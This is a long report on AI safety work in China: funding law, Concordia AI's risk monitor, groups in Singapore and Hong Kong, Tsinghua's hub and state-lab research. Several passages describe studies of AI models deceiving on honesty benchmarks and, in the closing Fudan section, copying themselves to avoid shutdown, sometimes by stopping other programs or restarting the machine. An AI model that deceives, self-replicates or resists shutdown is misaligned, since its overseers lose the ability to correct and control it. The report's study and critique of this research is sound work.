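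A temporary activity is much simpler. The foundation needs no office, but it needs a Chinese partner, which must be a state body, a people's organisation (an official body such as a trade union), a public institution or a registered social organisation. The new group is none of these, but a university or a scientific association could act as the partner. It would get any approvals it needed and tell the police the project's purpose, cost and source of funding at least 15 days in advance. The money would go into the partner's bank account, and the partner would have to account for it separately. The project could last up to a year, after which the partner would have to file again.

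This suits a conference or a short study, but not a new organisation that needs to rent an office and promise people jobs for three years. The partner also controls the money, so the researchers could do their planned work only as long as the partner agreed with it.

The foundation might do better to support a professor instead of the new group. Chinese universities are public institutions, so they qualify as partners, and they already have laboratories, students and state research grants. Article 53 also exempts exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, and between foreign and Chinese research institutes in natural science and engineering. Separate state rules govern these exchanges. The foundation cannot use the exemption itself, but it could pay for an American university's joint project with a Chinese one, though the police might object if the American university only passed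 on the money.

This route is the most likely to get $200,000 to someone in Beijing who studies loss of control. But the money would fund a research project inside a state university, and the professor in charge would have to think about promotion, publications and the university's Party committee. Researchers seeking the independence to say things that a university would not say would gain very little.

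They could instead register as a company, which is far easier than founding a nonprofit. Concordia AI did roughly this by becoming a social enterprise. The foundation still could not give them a grant, because companies are not on the list of permitted partners and the law bars foreign nonprofits from funding profit-making activities. Calling the grant a contract would not help much, because the law forbids "entrusting" work as well as financing it. An ordinary purchase, such as a newsletter subscription, is harder to classify, since the law doesn't define "activities". *Overseas NGO Law FAQs* (2016), a guide written as the law was being introduced, warned that any collaboration with a Chinese institution or individual could fall under the law.

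The law does not allow limited companies to serve as partners for temporary activities, but ChinaFile's *NGO Data Stocking Stuffers* (2017) found two in police records that had done so. Two cases from the law's first year are not much to rely on. A company does have one advantage in that the law covers only nonprofits, so a foreign business could hire the researchers to test a model, for example. But they would then be working for customers rather than a donor, and few customers want to buy research on how AI might escape human control in ten years.

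The last possibility is to set up the group outside mainland China. The foundation could fund a new organisation in Singapore or Hong Kong without mainland approval. But mainland law would treat that organisation as a foreign NGO, so it would face the same rules as the foundation if it paid a researcher in Beijing, and it would be too new to open an office there. The money would be useful only if the researchers moved. Hong Kong has also become a riskier place to take foreign money for anything that might look political. EU SEE (2026), a project that monitors conditions for civil society, reports that changes to the city's national security rules in March 2026 tightened controls on "foreign agents" and gave the police more power to demand passwords.

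### The same grant in Berkeley or London

In Berkeley, the researchers could set up a nonprofit corporation without asking a ministry to sponsor them. While they waited for the tax authorities to recognise it as a charity, an existing charity could hold the grant for them, a common arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. The foundation could decide as quickly as it liked, and Coefficient Giving approved a sum fifty times as large in 12 days.

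Funding a group in London would involve more paperwork for an American private foundation. The foundation must usually either show that a foreign group is equivalent to an American charity or monitor and report on how the group spends the money. British police would have no part in approving the grant. The group could start as an ordinary company and apply for charitable status later.

The US and UK both restrict political activity by charities. American charities may not support candidates for office, and a British charity may not exist for a political purpose. Within limits, charities in both countries can publicly criticise the government, argue for new laws and say that AI companies are endangering everyone. A group that wants to go beyond those limits can give up charitable status and keep operating. In China, a group that keeps operating after losing its registration is illegal.

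### What Chinese donors pay for

A Chinese donor would avoid most of these problems, because the Overseas NGO Law does not apply to domestic money. According to ICNL, the original Charity Law of 2016 made it easier to raise money at home, while the Overseas NGO Law of the same year made it harder to get money from abroad. Before 2016, only a few organisations, mostly close to the government, could ask the public for donations. Now any registered charity can apply for permission to do so.

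China has plenty of charitable money. China Daily, citing the Ministry of Civil Affairs, reports that donations have passed 200 billion yuan ($28 billion). The figure recorded for 2023 was much lower, at 151 billion yuan, and the two probably count different things. Even a tiny share of the lower figure would transform the AI safety field. One per cent of what charities received for scientific research in 2023 would have paid for about a hundred grants like the one in the example.

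Companies give most of the money donated to charity in China, and some of the most prominent corporate donors also build AI. In 2018 people gave 3.17 billion yuan through online donation platforms, the vast majority of it through three run by Tencent, Alibaba and Alibaba's affiliate Ant. ByteDance got permission to run its own platform in 2022. America's technology donors mostly give as individuals and can risk annoying the industry, but a Chinese company that gives to charity has to consider the officials who regulate it. If Alibaba paid for research arguing that models like its own could cause a catastrophe, it would be criticising its own products and an industry that the government wants to grow.

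The authorities also see charity as a way to redistribute wealth and advance "common prosperity", the campaign to reduce inequality, according to China Daily. Article 92 of the Charity Law provides special preferences for helping the poor, responding to emergencies and contributing to "significant national strategies". Donors can earn official goodwill without risk by building a school or paying for flood relief. They get no such benefit from supporting an obscure group with alarming views and, under the new disclosure rules, may see their names published next to the group's.

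China's leaders have said that AI must remain under human control, so a donor could cite the mention of national strategies and present research on the subject as support for official policy. This argument would work better for technical research than for criticism of Chinese companies.

No Chinese foundation or individual appears to have announced a programme on catastrophic AI risk, but a private gift could easily have gone unnoticed. The Charity Law lets donors give directly to beneficiaries, and they can also use charitable trusts, which only have to file documents with the civil affairs office. There were 1,655 such trusts at the end of 2023, holding more than 6.5 billion yuan. A rich person worried about AI could use one to pay for research without founding an organisation. The main obstacle would be finding independent researchers to fund.

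### Could the field have started under these rules?

Nathan Labenz argued on Cognitive Revolution in August 2026 that the "permissionless" American nonprofit sector could produce the field of AI safety because its founders "don't have to get permission from the government". As he understands it, Chinese nonprofits mostly provide services that address a recognised social problem, and Chinese donors support causes that everyone already agrees are good. In his view, a field that began on the fringe could not start among Chinese nonprofits, so work on it did not begin in China until university professors took it up.

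Under Chinese rules, the founders of the Singularity Institute, an American nonprofit, would have needed an official to vouch for them in 2000, when almost no expert opinion supported their concerns. Officials who must answer for a group's behaviour have strong reason to refuse one whose idea has only a 5% chance of being important, even though donors can choose to fund it.

But other causes have grown in China before they had official approval. Women's groups pushed for the domestic violence law that took effect in 2016, though most people had regarded such violence as a private matter. Environmental groups became numerous, and since 2015 those registered at city level or above have been able to sue polluters in the public interest. ICNL quotes the Chinese scholar Yu Keping, who argued in 2011 that civil society had much more room in practice than the law gave it.

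These examples weaken Labenz's argument less than they seem to. Most of the growth came before 2017, when groups could register as businesses and fund themselves with foreign grants. Pollution and domestic violence also had visible victims, and the government eventually decided to reduce both. Causes it saw as a threat did badly under the same laws. The authorities closed the offices of Yirenping, a leading anti-discrimination group, in 2014 and 2015, and have harassed or shut many labour groups. Officials' opinion of a cause seems to matter at least as much as the wording of the rules.

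AI safety probably falls between these cases. The government says it wants safe AI, as it says it wants clean air. But an environmental group can sue a chemical plant without challenging national policy, whereas a group that wanted to slow down Alibaba or DeepSeek would be opposing one of the country's main economic ambitions.

The timing is a more serious problem for Labenz's argument. From 2000 to 2016, foreign donors could fund informal Chinese groups fairly easily and American AI safety nonprofits were already operating, but no notable Chinese counterpart appeared. The Overseas NGO Law cannot explain that. A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone in China wanted to start such a group, and that Western donors, who had little money for AI safety themselves, weren't looking for one. The law began to matter later, once people such as Zhu Xiaohu of CSAGI were trying to do the work and paying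 for it themselves.

France, Germany and Japan also appear to lack a comparable field, which counts against a purely legal explanation. At an event in Beijing that Labenz attended in July 2026, speakers counted only about sixteen AI safety hubs worldwide, so most countries with permissive laws evidently don't have one. Even where the law allows nonprofits, they need people who want to run them and people who want to fund them.

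Labenz is therefore probably right that rules like China's would have stopped the American field from starting. Even under American rules, though, China would have needed a donor like Jaan Tallinn to start such a field, either someone Chinese or a foreigner willing to fund people in Beijing.

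## Concordia AI and the groups based in Singapore and Hong Kong

Concordia AI, in Beijing, is the closest thing mainland China has to the independent AI safety groups of Berkeley and London. It calls itself a social enterprise, meaning a business with a public purpose. Its founder probably registered it as a company, in which case it never needed an official sponsor. Two much smaller groups chose to avoid the mainland's rules by working from Singapore and Hong Kong.

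### Brian Tse and Concordia's business form

Brian Tse, who founded and runs Concordia, described his career in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an autumn 2025 interview with Nathan Labenz. He started in AI at Tsinghua University, became interested in how to govern it after the program AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, and went to Britain as an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release GPT-2, an early language model. GovAI's *Brian Tse*, a biography on its website, adds that he wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter. Back in Beijing, he helped BAAI, the state-backed lab, write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution, and founded Concordia at about the same time. Hardly anyone else had contacts at OpenAI, Oxford and BAAI, which probably helps explain why Concordia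 grew while groups such as CSAGI did not.

Outsiders describe Concordia differently. GovAI's biography calls it "Concordia Consulting", Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* calls it a "Beijing-based startup", and SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), on a Singapore government site, calls it a social enterprise. Chinese national law has no separate legal form for social enterprises, so the term could cover either a company or a registered nonprofit. The name "Concordia Consulting" suggests a company that sells advice. None of these biographies gives its income, clients or staff size.

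Concordia's income matters because it both advises AI developers and scores their models. Labenz suggested FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, as the nearest American equivalent, and Tse agreed that the two had much in common. FAR.AI also does paid work for AI companies, but in *We are committed to transparency* it limits income from for-profit developers to 10% of its annual revenue and promises to disclose how much of its revenue comes from consulting for them. It has also turned down contracts that would have restricted its right to publish. Readers would need similar figures from Concordia to check Tse's description of it as "independent", which may well be accurate.

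### Standards, frameworks and forums

Concordia helps write China's national AI standards and advises government bodies. It also works with AI labs and companies on their safety practices. In 2025 it wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. The framework sets "red lines" for dangers that nobody should accept and "yellow lines" for early warning that a model is approaching a red line.

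Concordia's staff then contributed to a technical report that applied the framework to more than 20 models. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, deception, AI research without human control, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Several of these could involve people losing control of AI, so a Chinese state-backed lab was testing for much the same disasters that worry American nonprofits. The February update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), describes AI safety as "a global public good" and invokes the "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety should improve as fast as capability, which would form a 45-degree line on a graph of the two.

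Much of Concordia's other work is international. Kwan Yee Ng, a senior programme manager, handles its work with the United Nations, at the global AI summits and in unofficial talks between experts, according to Oxford AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Ng has also helped write the International AI Safety Report. The group has also published a report on AI safety in Singapore and brings experts together at conferences there, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

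Concordia also holds a yearly forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xi Jinping attended the conference for the first time in July 2026. Speakers at that year's forum included Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy. According to Concordia, they discussed open-weight models and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Many Americans who fear an AI catastrophe expect it to begin with recursive self-improvement, and at least one group in China can put the subject on the programme of a major official event.

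For foreign readers, Concordia's most useful products are probably its yearly *State of AI Safety in China* report and its English newsletter, which came out about every two weeks in autumn 2026. Both explain Chinese policy and opinion sympathetically. Tse told Labenz about a survey in which the Chinese public thought that artificial general intelligence could threaten human existence but still wanted it developed, because they believed people could largely control the risks. He linked this optimism to people's experience of economic growth. Income per person in China has grown more than 140-fold since his parents were born in Fujian province around the 1960s. Tse admits that the surveys are limited, but if they are accurate, an alarmist campaign would have trouble finding an audience even if the government allowed it.

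### The risk monitor

In late 2025 Concordia launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, a public website that compares models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. In each area, some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as knowledge that would help someone make a pathogen, and others measure safeguards, such as whether the model refuses to share that knowledge. Concordia combines the results into a Risk Index, which gives the worst scores to very capable models with poor safeguards. A weak model with no safeguards can score better than a strong model with fairly good ones.

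Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* summarises the first edition of the monitoring, for the third quarter of 2025. On one measure of safeguards, only 40% of models scored above 80, and 20% scored below 60. Only Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models consistently scored above 80, so no Chinese developer's models did, and neither did Google's.

The results on honesty were worse. The platform uses MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when a prompt gives it a reason to lie. Only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning sign for loss of control, because a dishonest model could mislead people about its abilities or intentions. That is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect, because a model that lies when a test prompt pushes it to is still far from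 escaping its developers' control.

Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that by the first quarter of that year, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One would expect this if companies mostly fix the problems they know how to fix. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents and quickly check whether it does. Developers have no comparably simple way to make a model honest when lying would help it achieve a goal, or to confirm that it will stay honest outside a test.

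Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July 2026, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. This is consistent with the finding that misuse safeguards were improving, because the index can rise if dangerous abilities grow faster than safeguards. The new version may also measure risk differently, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

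The monitor probably understates the danger of misuse from open-weight models, which include most of the leading Chinese ones. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and a test of the original version won't measure this risk.

### What Concordia can criticise

Concordia publishes the monitor's results in Chinese and English, so Chinese officials and customers can easily read that their country's models have weaker safeguards than Claude or GPT. Concordia also raises awkward questions about national policy, as in a September 2026 newsletter article headed "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?"

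Concordia AI's criticism of the government is mild and usually comes with something positive. In 2025 TC260, an official standards body, issued guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* noted that the guidelines did "not explicitly address frontier risks" but added that they created systems and communication channels that might eventually help in a catastrophe. *AI Safety in China #21* observed that China's first national standards on AI security focused on current harms. The newsletter can also pass on criticism from official sources, such as a state-affiliated think tank's finding that Chinese tests look more at whether models comply with domestic laws and values, while foreign tests put more weight on frontier risks and malicious intentions.

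Some American and British groups are much more confrontational. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, publicly grades AI companies. For its July 2026 report, seven outside reviewers judged nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The companies did worst on existential safety, and the report found their measures inadequate to stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control. China's Alibaba and DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral did not answer the institute's survey.

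Concordia's monitor scores models, whereas the institute grades companies on their conduct. A Chinese company can respond to a bad score from Concordia by improving its next model, without anyone accusing its managers of recklessness.

Other groups go to court, lobby politicians or spend money on elections. Encode, an American advocacy group, filed a brief in December 2024 supporting Elon Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, and ControlAI, in London, presses members of Parliament for binding rules on superintelligence. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that political action committees concerned with AI safety had become a major source of money before the American midterms. Their main opponent, a committee that launched with more than $100 million from investors and an OpenAI co-founder, reported no new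 donations in the latest quarter.

Tse describes Concordia doing nothing like this. Concordia needs invitations to standards committees and the cooperation of AI labs, and it would probably lose both if it demanded that DeepSeek stop training its next model. Tse also told Labenz that technology and policy circles are closely connected in Chinese cities, whereas Silicon Valley and Washington have very different cultures. In China, a group that offends a company may therefore also offend the officials who work with that company. The title of his *Time* article, "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.", makes its demand of Washington.

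Concordia may prefer to work this way, as many American research groups do. But an American researcher who finds FAR.AI too polite can join or start a campaign group, while a researcher in Beijing with the same complaint about Concordia would have no obvious alternative. Concordia's caution therefore affects public debate in China much more than FAR.AI's does in the United States.

### Singapore

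In 2025 Yuanyuan Sun asked donors on Manifund for $20,000 to set up a nonprofit in Singapore. The proposal, *AI Governance Exchange (focus on China, AI safety), Seed Funding*, raised $12,365. Sun had a physics degree from Oxford and had been a machine learning engineer. The other member of the team, Jeffery Wang, had researched policy for ByteDance in Beijing. They had been working remotely and living on their savings, and had raised no money in the previous 12 months.

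Their budget shows how easy it is to found such a group outside the mainland. They expected to pay $2,000 for incorporation and legal advice, $1,500 for a local director, $1,000 for a company secretary, bookkeeping and an audit, and $500 for a virtual office. They did not need to find a government sponsor. The money they raised would cover these costs and about a month of work in Singapore if neither of them took a stipend.

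AI Governance Exchange wanted to explain the Chinese government to Western organisations that were planning crisis hotlines and talks with China. It also planned to give Chinese labs material on foreign rules, such as the European Union's code of practice, and to help other groups demonstrate dangerous AI abilities in ways that would persuade Chinese policymakers. Singapore was about to host ICLR, a large machine learning conference, where Chinese and American researchers who could not easily visit each other's countries could meet.

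Asked how the group differed from Concordia, Sun said that a Singapore base allowed work that Chinese organisations could not do "due to sensitivity concerns", but gave no examples. Sun also turned down fiscal sponsorship because it would have required registering in the United States, so staying neutral was already costing the group money before it had an office.

### Hong Kong

AI Safety Hong Kong has even less money. In a 2026 request on Manifund, it reported that it had raised no money and that volunteers with full-time jobs ran it at their own expense. It asked for at least $20,000 to keep going for a year and ideally $85,000, which would also pay for the city's first AI safety conference in 2027. Even then, the core team would be unpaid.

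It had nevertheless attracted more than 400 newsletter subscribers in six months. Its monthly webinars usually drew over 50 people, and its reading groups had 40 or more sign-ups for 25 to 30 places. It was helping to start a student group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and planned two five-week introductory courses for 10 to 15 people each. One of its organisers, Kenneth Chan, also runs Effective Altruism Hong Kong, so the effective altruism movement, which struggled on the mainland, is still trying to build an AI safety field in Hong Kong.

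The group chose Hong Kong because Chinese AI companies incorporate and raise capital there and because the city has its own legal system. A growing number of people cross from Shenzhen for the group's events, so it does not have to organise anything on the mainland, where the law on foreign NGOs would apply to it. But the organisers worry that the group could remain "a small English-speaking bubble" and that the people it trains will take jobs abroad.

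Hong Kong also has political risks that Singapore does not. In its request, the group says that none of its activities break national security laws and that it takes part in policy through official consultations "rather than lobbying". A reading group in London would have no reason to include these statements. Singapore gives a group more distance from Beijing, but it is a flight away from the labs the group wants to influence.

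Being based in Singapore or Hong Kong does not protect a group from suspicion about its donors. Some effective altruists fear that if Western money created many Chinese safety groups, Beijing would see them as a foreign influence operation and turn against AI safety altogether. Even a group that depends on small online donations from foreigners would find it hard to prove that it was not part of such an operation.

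### American criticism of ties with China

Groups that work with Chinese institutions also come under suspicion in the United States. In December 2025 the consultancy Strategy Risks published an investigation of Western universities' research with two state-backed labs, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI) and Zhejiang Lab. According to the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), the labs had written about 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020.

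The critics are concerned about surveillance. SAIRI's director is a senior scientist from CETC, the company that built the policing system behind mass detention in Xinjiang. Zhejiang Lab works with six institutes of the Chinese military. Britain's research funding agency gave $13 million to a University of Bath programme that named Zhejiang Lab as a partner. The programme studied gait recognition, which can identify people whose faces are hidden. The critics also found that only two of the roughly 30 AI ethics centres they looked at had publicly condemned Chinese abuses of AI between 2020 and 2025. They want universities to check partners' human rights records and disclose all their foreign partners.

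The evidence on money is weaker than the press release's title suggests. SAIRI's papers acknowledged the US National Science Foundation 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once. This often means only that an American co-author had a grant, and according to the investigation, Chinese labs are rarely direct recipients. One of the examples, AlphaTracker, is a tool for tracking laboratory mice. The critics answer that joint work spreads knowledge no matter who holds the grant, and that methods for tracking mice can be used on people. This is a fair point about computer vision, but it applies to published research whether or not a Chinese lab helped write it.

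People who favour contact argue that Americans could suffer too if a Chinese model helped someone make a pathogen or escaped its developers' control, so Americans have an interest in Chinese labs knowing how to prevent it. Sun similarly argues against relying on export controls alone, because Chinese models are catching up anyway, and racing ahead with self-improving AI becomes riskier for the United States when several countries have powerful systems. The US and Chinese governments seem to accept part of this reasoning. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to SCSP, although President Trump still intended to outpace China.

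Critics and defenders are mostly talking about different research. Critics object to work such as helping a police contractor recognise people by their walk, which does nothing to prevent an AI catastrophe. Defenders have in mind work such as a shared test for whether models lie, which is of little use for finding protesters. Alignment research is harder to classify, because methods that make a model follow its developers' wishes could also make it censor more reliably.

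Checking individual partners could resolve many of these cases, but a cautious American donor may decide that any Chinese AI lab is too risky. Similar names also make it easy to confuse organisations. SAIRI, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, is separate from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, with which Concordia wrote its framework.

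## Tsinghua's AI safety hub and research in universities and state labs

In mainland China, university professors do much of the AI safety research that nonprofits do in the United States and Britain, and state-backed labs do a good share of the rest. In July 2026 Tsinghua University in Beijing, one of the country's most prestigious, opened a centre that its founders hope will resemble the shared offices where many Western safety researchers work.

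### The hub at Tsinghua

Tsinghua University reported the opening of its Qingzhi AI Safety Hub (清智人工智能安全枢纽) on 21 July. *Anquan* (安全) can mean either safety or security, so English speakers also call it a security hub. The research presented at the opening was recognisably about safety. Nathan Labenz, who described the day on Cognitive Revolution, saw Chinese researchers show slides with the logos of Apollo Research, METR, Palisade Research and the UK AI Security Institute, all of which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour.

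The hub's founding board has five members, including a European professor who is taking a post at Tsinghua to help run the hub. Labenz doesn't name any of them because the rules of his trip barred him from naming anyone he met. The hub is part of Tsinghua's College of AI, which the university founded in April 2024. The college's dean, Andrew Yao, won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and wants the college to match MIT and Stanford.

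Several speakers said they wanted the hub to resemble Constellation in Berkeley and LISA, the London Initiative for Safe AI. Both give desks to people from many small organisations and to researchers who would otherwise work alone. The Beijing hub plans to host visiting foreign researchers and pay for its students to visit hubs abroad. But Beijing has hardly any small safety organisations that need desks, so students and visiting academics will probably fill most of the hub. It may do more for international exchange than for people who want to start something new.

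Visas could also limit the exchange. A well-known professor at another Chinese university told the South China Morning Post (*What a visit to China's AI labs reveals about the battle*, 2026) that he had come home partly because Western countries were refusing visas to more and more of his Chinese doctoral candidates. Academic visits between China and the United States had become "tricky and sensitive".

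The hub's most unusual feature is its funding, which Labenz heard came from neither the government nor the university. He took it to be some kind of philanthropy, though he says he did not fully understand the arrangement. The donor could be a Chinese company, a rich individual or a foreign foundation working through Tsinghua. If it is a private Chinese citizen, this may be the first visible example of the kind of patron that AI safety in China has lacked. Labenz thinks the gift shows that loss of control over AI is now respectable enough for Chinese donors and universities to support. But the university can still decide what people at the hub say in public.

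### Professors in place of nonprofits

Researchers at a Chinese university avoid most of the obstacles that face a new nonprofit. A professor interested in why models deceive people can assign a doctoral student to the question without finding an official sponsor. Labenz thinks Chinese academia took up AI safety faster than American academia but more slowly than American nonprofits.

He suggests that the encouragement came from China's top leadership. Xi Jinping said in his speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 that the faster AI advances, "the more rapidly safeguards against loss of control must improve". Professors can quote that in grant applications. But Chinese groups were publishing on loss of control well before the speech, so it can explain only the recent growth. It probably matters as much that Chinese researchers who worried about AI had few alternatives to academia. Many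 of their American counterparts went to nonprofits or to the safety teams of AI companies, which left fewer of them to become professors.

Some of the new academic centres describe their work in bold terms. The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Superalignment has more than 50 researchers from fields such as AI, psychology, brain science and ethics, according to Beijing Normal University's *Laboratory Profile*. "Superalignment" means making AI pursue human aims even when it is much cleverer than people. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the laboratory, and its stated goals include training people to work on the safety of superintelligence. Other centres combine safety work with support for the AI industry, which few American safety nonprofits would promise. Peking University's Center for AI Safety and Governance has the core mission of preventing risks from cutting-edge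 AI, but it is also meant to safeguard "the healthy growth of China's AI sector", according to the university's *Centers for AI+Humanities and Social Sciences*.

### What academic careers reward

Chinese computer scientists, like American ones, earn promotion mainly by publishing in highly ranked journals and conferences and winning research grants. Many departments use a China Computer Federation list that sorts conferences into three grades. A new test, attack or defence makes a good conference paper, but a researcher gets no credit for even a well-argued long essay on how AI might take over the world.

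The papers that Labenz discusses fit this pattern. *DeceptionBench* (2025) measures how often models deceive. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) shows how to make the models that control robots fail, and six months later the same group published *STRONG-VLA*, a two-step training method that makes such models harder to disrupt. Publishing a weakness and then a partial fix is a good way to do science, and it also gives the group two papers.

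Researchers do study harder questions when they can turn them into experiments. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (2026) starts from one of the oldest concerns in the American field, that a model can comply on the surface while its internal workings remain unaligned. At an event around the July conference, a Chinese team presented a way to confine dangerous knowledge to particular "experts", the sections of a model that switch on for different inputs, so that a developer could remove those sections before releasing the model for anyone to download. Labenz thought the method was nearly identical to work he admired by Anthropic and the American company AE Studio.

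Much of the demand, though, is for help with products people already use. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that Tsinghua and the payments company Ant Group published a five-layer framework for securing OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, when it became a craze in China in early 2026. In November 2026 Alibaba and Huazhong University of Science and Technology agreed to set up a joint research centre with nine initial projects. The projects cover attacks on large models, the security of agents and devices, software security, and privacy, according to TMTPost's *华中科技大学与阿里巴巴联合成立AI前沿安全研究中心*. Work on agents may help people keep control of more capable systems later, but a company that pays for research will naturally start with the problems its customers have now.

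Labenz also asked several people whether anyone was trying to give an AI a character based on Confucian ethics, much as Anthropic has tried to shape the character of its model Claude with a written constitution. Nobody was. "We're all engineers," one professor told him, adding that their generation was probably the weakest in Chinese history on traditional philosophy. The researchers he met mostly wanted AI to follow clear rules reliably. Engineers in any country would probably want the same, though this preference also suits a government that values obedience.

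The safety professor told Labenz that colleagues did not share estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe. He also said that the focus of *AI 2027* on rivalry between the United States and China could scare people in China away from discussing the scenario. In it, Chinese agents steal an American company's most advanced model, so an employee of a Chinese state university has good reason to avoid the subject. His lack of interest in sharing estimates is weaker evidence of political caution, because many American computer science professors would find the habit just as odd, and Labenz was partly comparing professors with nonprofit staff.

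### State grants

The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, announced a programme on the foundations of generative AI in December 2023. Its topics included aligning large models with human values and safety requirements, and evaluating their output. Researchers could already get state funding for related subjects, such as making AI systems explainable, but the new programme let them propose alignment research explicitly and expect reviewers to understand why it mattered. Since then, state support has been most visible in new institutions, such as the Beijing Key Laboratory.

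The foundation's grants are of little use to anyone trying to work independently, because applicants need a registered host institution, normally a university or research institute. Most applications go in once a year, in March, and the results come out around August, whereas an American donor can approve a project in days. But a standard grant for an established researcher lasts four years. Many Western nonprofits would envy funding of that length, which lets a professor see a student through most of a doctorate.

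Other scientists review the applications, and they favour problems that a laboratory can make progress on, such as finding out which parts of a model produce deception. A proposal to study whether Alibaba should stop training larger models would not suit them, even if no official ever saw it.

### Shanghai AI Lab and the 45-degree law

The best-known Chinese idea about AI safety, the 45-degree law, came from a speech that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, gave at the World AI Conference in July 2024. Zhou wanted safety to keep pace with capability, along a 45-degree line on a graph of the two, but allowed for short-term departures. He thought AI was then below the line and said it should not stay there for long. He also said it should not stay above the line for long, because that would hold back technology and industry.

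The second condition distinguishes Zhou from many Western safety advocates, who would see no harm in being too safe for a while. It also makes the principle easy for a Chinese official to accept, since it presents safety as half of a development plan. But the principle is demanding if taken literally, because it requires slowing the growth of capability whenever safety falls behind and researchers cannot speed up safety research.

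The law's weakness is that its two axes have no common scale. A lab can measure capability with mathematics problems and safety with the share of harmful requests a model refuses, but there is no natural way to equate points on one with points on the other. A developer could put almost any model on the line by changing the scales. Labenz still found the image useful, and thought that Chinese models were visibly below the line in 2026. The Chinese researchers he met did not really dispute this.

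Zhou and his colleagues tried to make the principle more exact in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which describes three layers of safety work. In the first, developers train a model to behave roughly as people want. In the second, people can inspect its reasoning and intervene while it works. In the third, the system can examine and correct itself. The third is still mostly an aspiration, and one difficulty is that people would have to trust an AI system's judgment about its own faults.

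The lab also trains models, so it can test its own advice. In 2025 it published SafeWork-R1, made by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Its researchers reported that scores on safety benchmarks rose by an average of about 47%, with no loss of general ability. This shows that developers can improve both at once on today's tests, but not that they could keep doing so with much more capable systems, as the law requires. *R²AI* (2025), a later paper with Zhou as senior author, accepts that existing safety training is brittle. It proposes using constant simulated attacks to make safety measures evolve along with the model, much as an immune system adapts.

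The red and yellow lines in the framework that the lab wrote with Concordia AI give the principle some practical force. A model short of the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. Beyond the yellow line, the developer should add safeguards and restrict who can use the model. Beyond the red line, it should suspend development or release. When the lab first tested leading models against the framework, in July 2025, it found none past a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuading and manipulating people, and for most models the lab could not rule out the yellow zone on biological and chemical risks. On self-replication, most were green and a few reasoning models were yellow. The framework is voluntary, so a company that found its model in the red zone would decide for itself whether to stop.

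### Two studies from Fudan University

Seven months before those tests, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai had announced that AI had crossed the red line for self-replication. *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. The researchers connected each model to software that let it plan, run commands on a computer and read the results. They then told each one to copy itself and gave it no further help. An attempt counted as a success only if a separate copy was running at the end.

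Llama copied itself in five of ten attempts, and Qwen in nine. The models worked out which files they needed, started the copy and dealt with problems, sometimes by stopping other programs or restarting the machine. In further experiments, the researchers had models copy themselves to avoid being shut down, and had copies make more copies. They warned that this could eventually lead to an uncontrolled population of AI systems. The warning suggests that Chinese professors, despite their reputation for avoiding speculation, can write about catastrophe fairly freely if they attach it to an experiment.

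The experiment was much easier than an escape in the real world. The machine already had the models' parameters and suitable hardware, and the models had permission to run commands. No one was defending the computer, and the copy stayed on the same machine. Much of the task amounted to copying files and starting a server. The models also acted on instructions, so the main result shows what they can do but is little evidence of what they would do unprompted. Each model had only ten attempts, so the success rates are rough estimates.

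These limits help explain why OpenAI and Google had rated the risk from their own, stronger models as very low, and may also explain why Shanghai AI Lab later put most models in the green zone. A serious escape would require a model to obtain its own parameters, break into or rent another computer, and keep running while people tried to stop it. Two Chinese groups a few miles apart could draw the "red line" in different places, although the term suggests a fixed standard.

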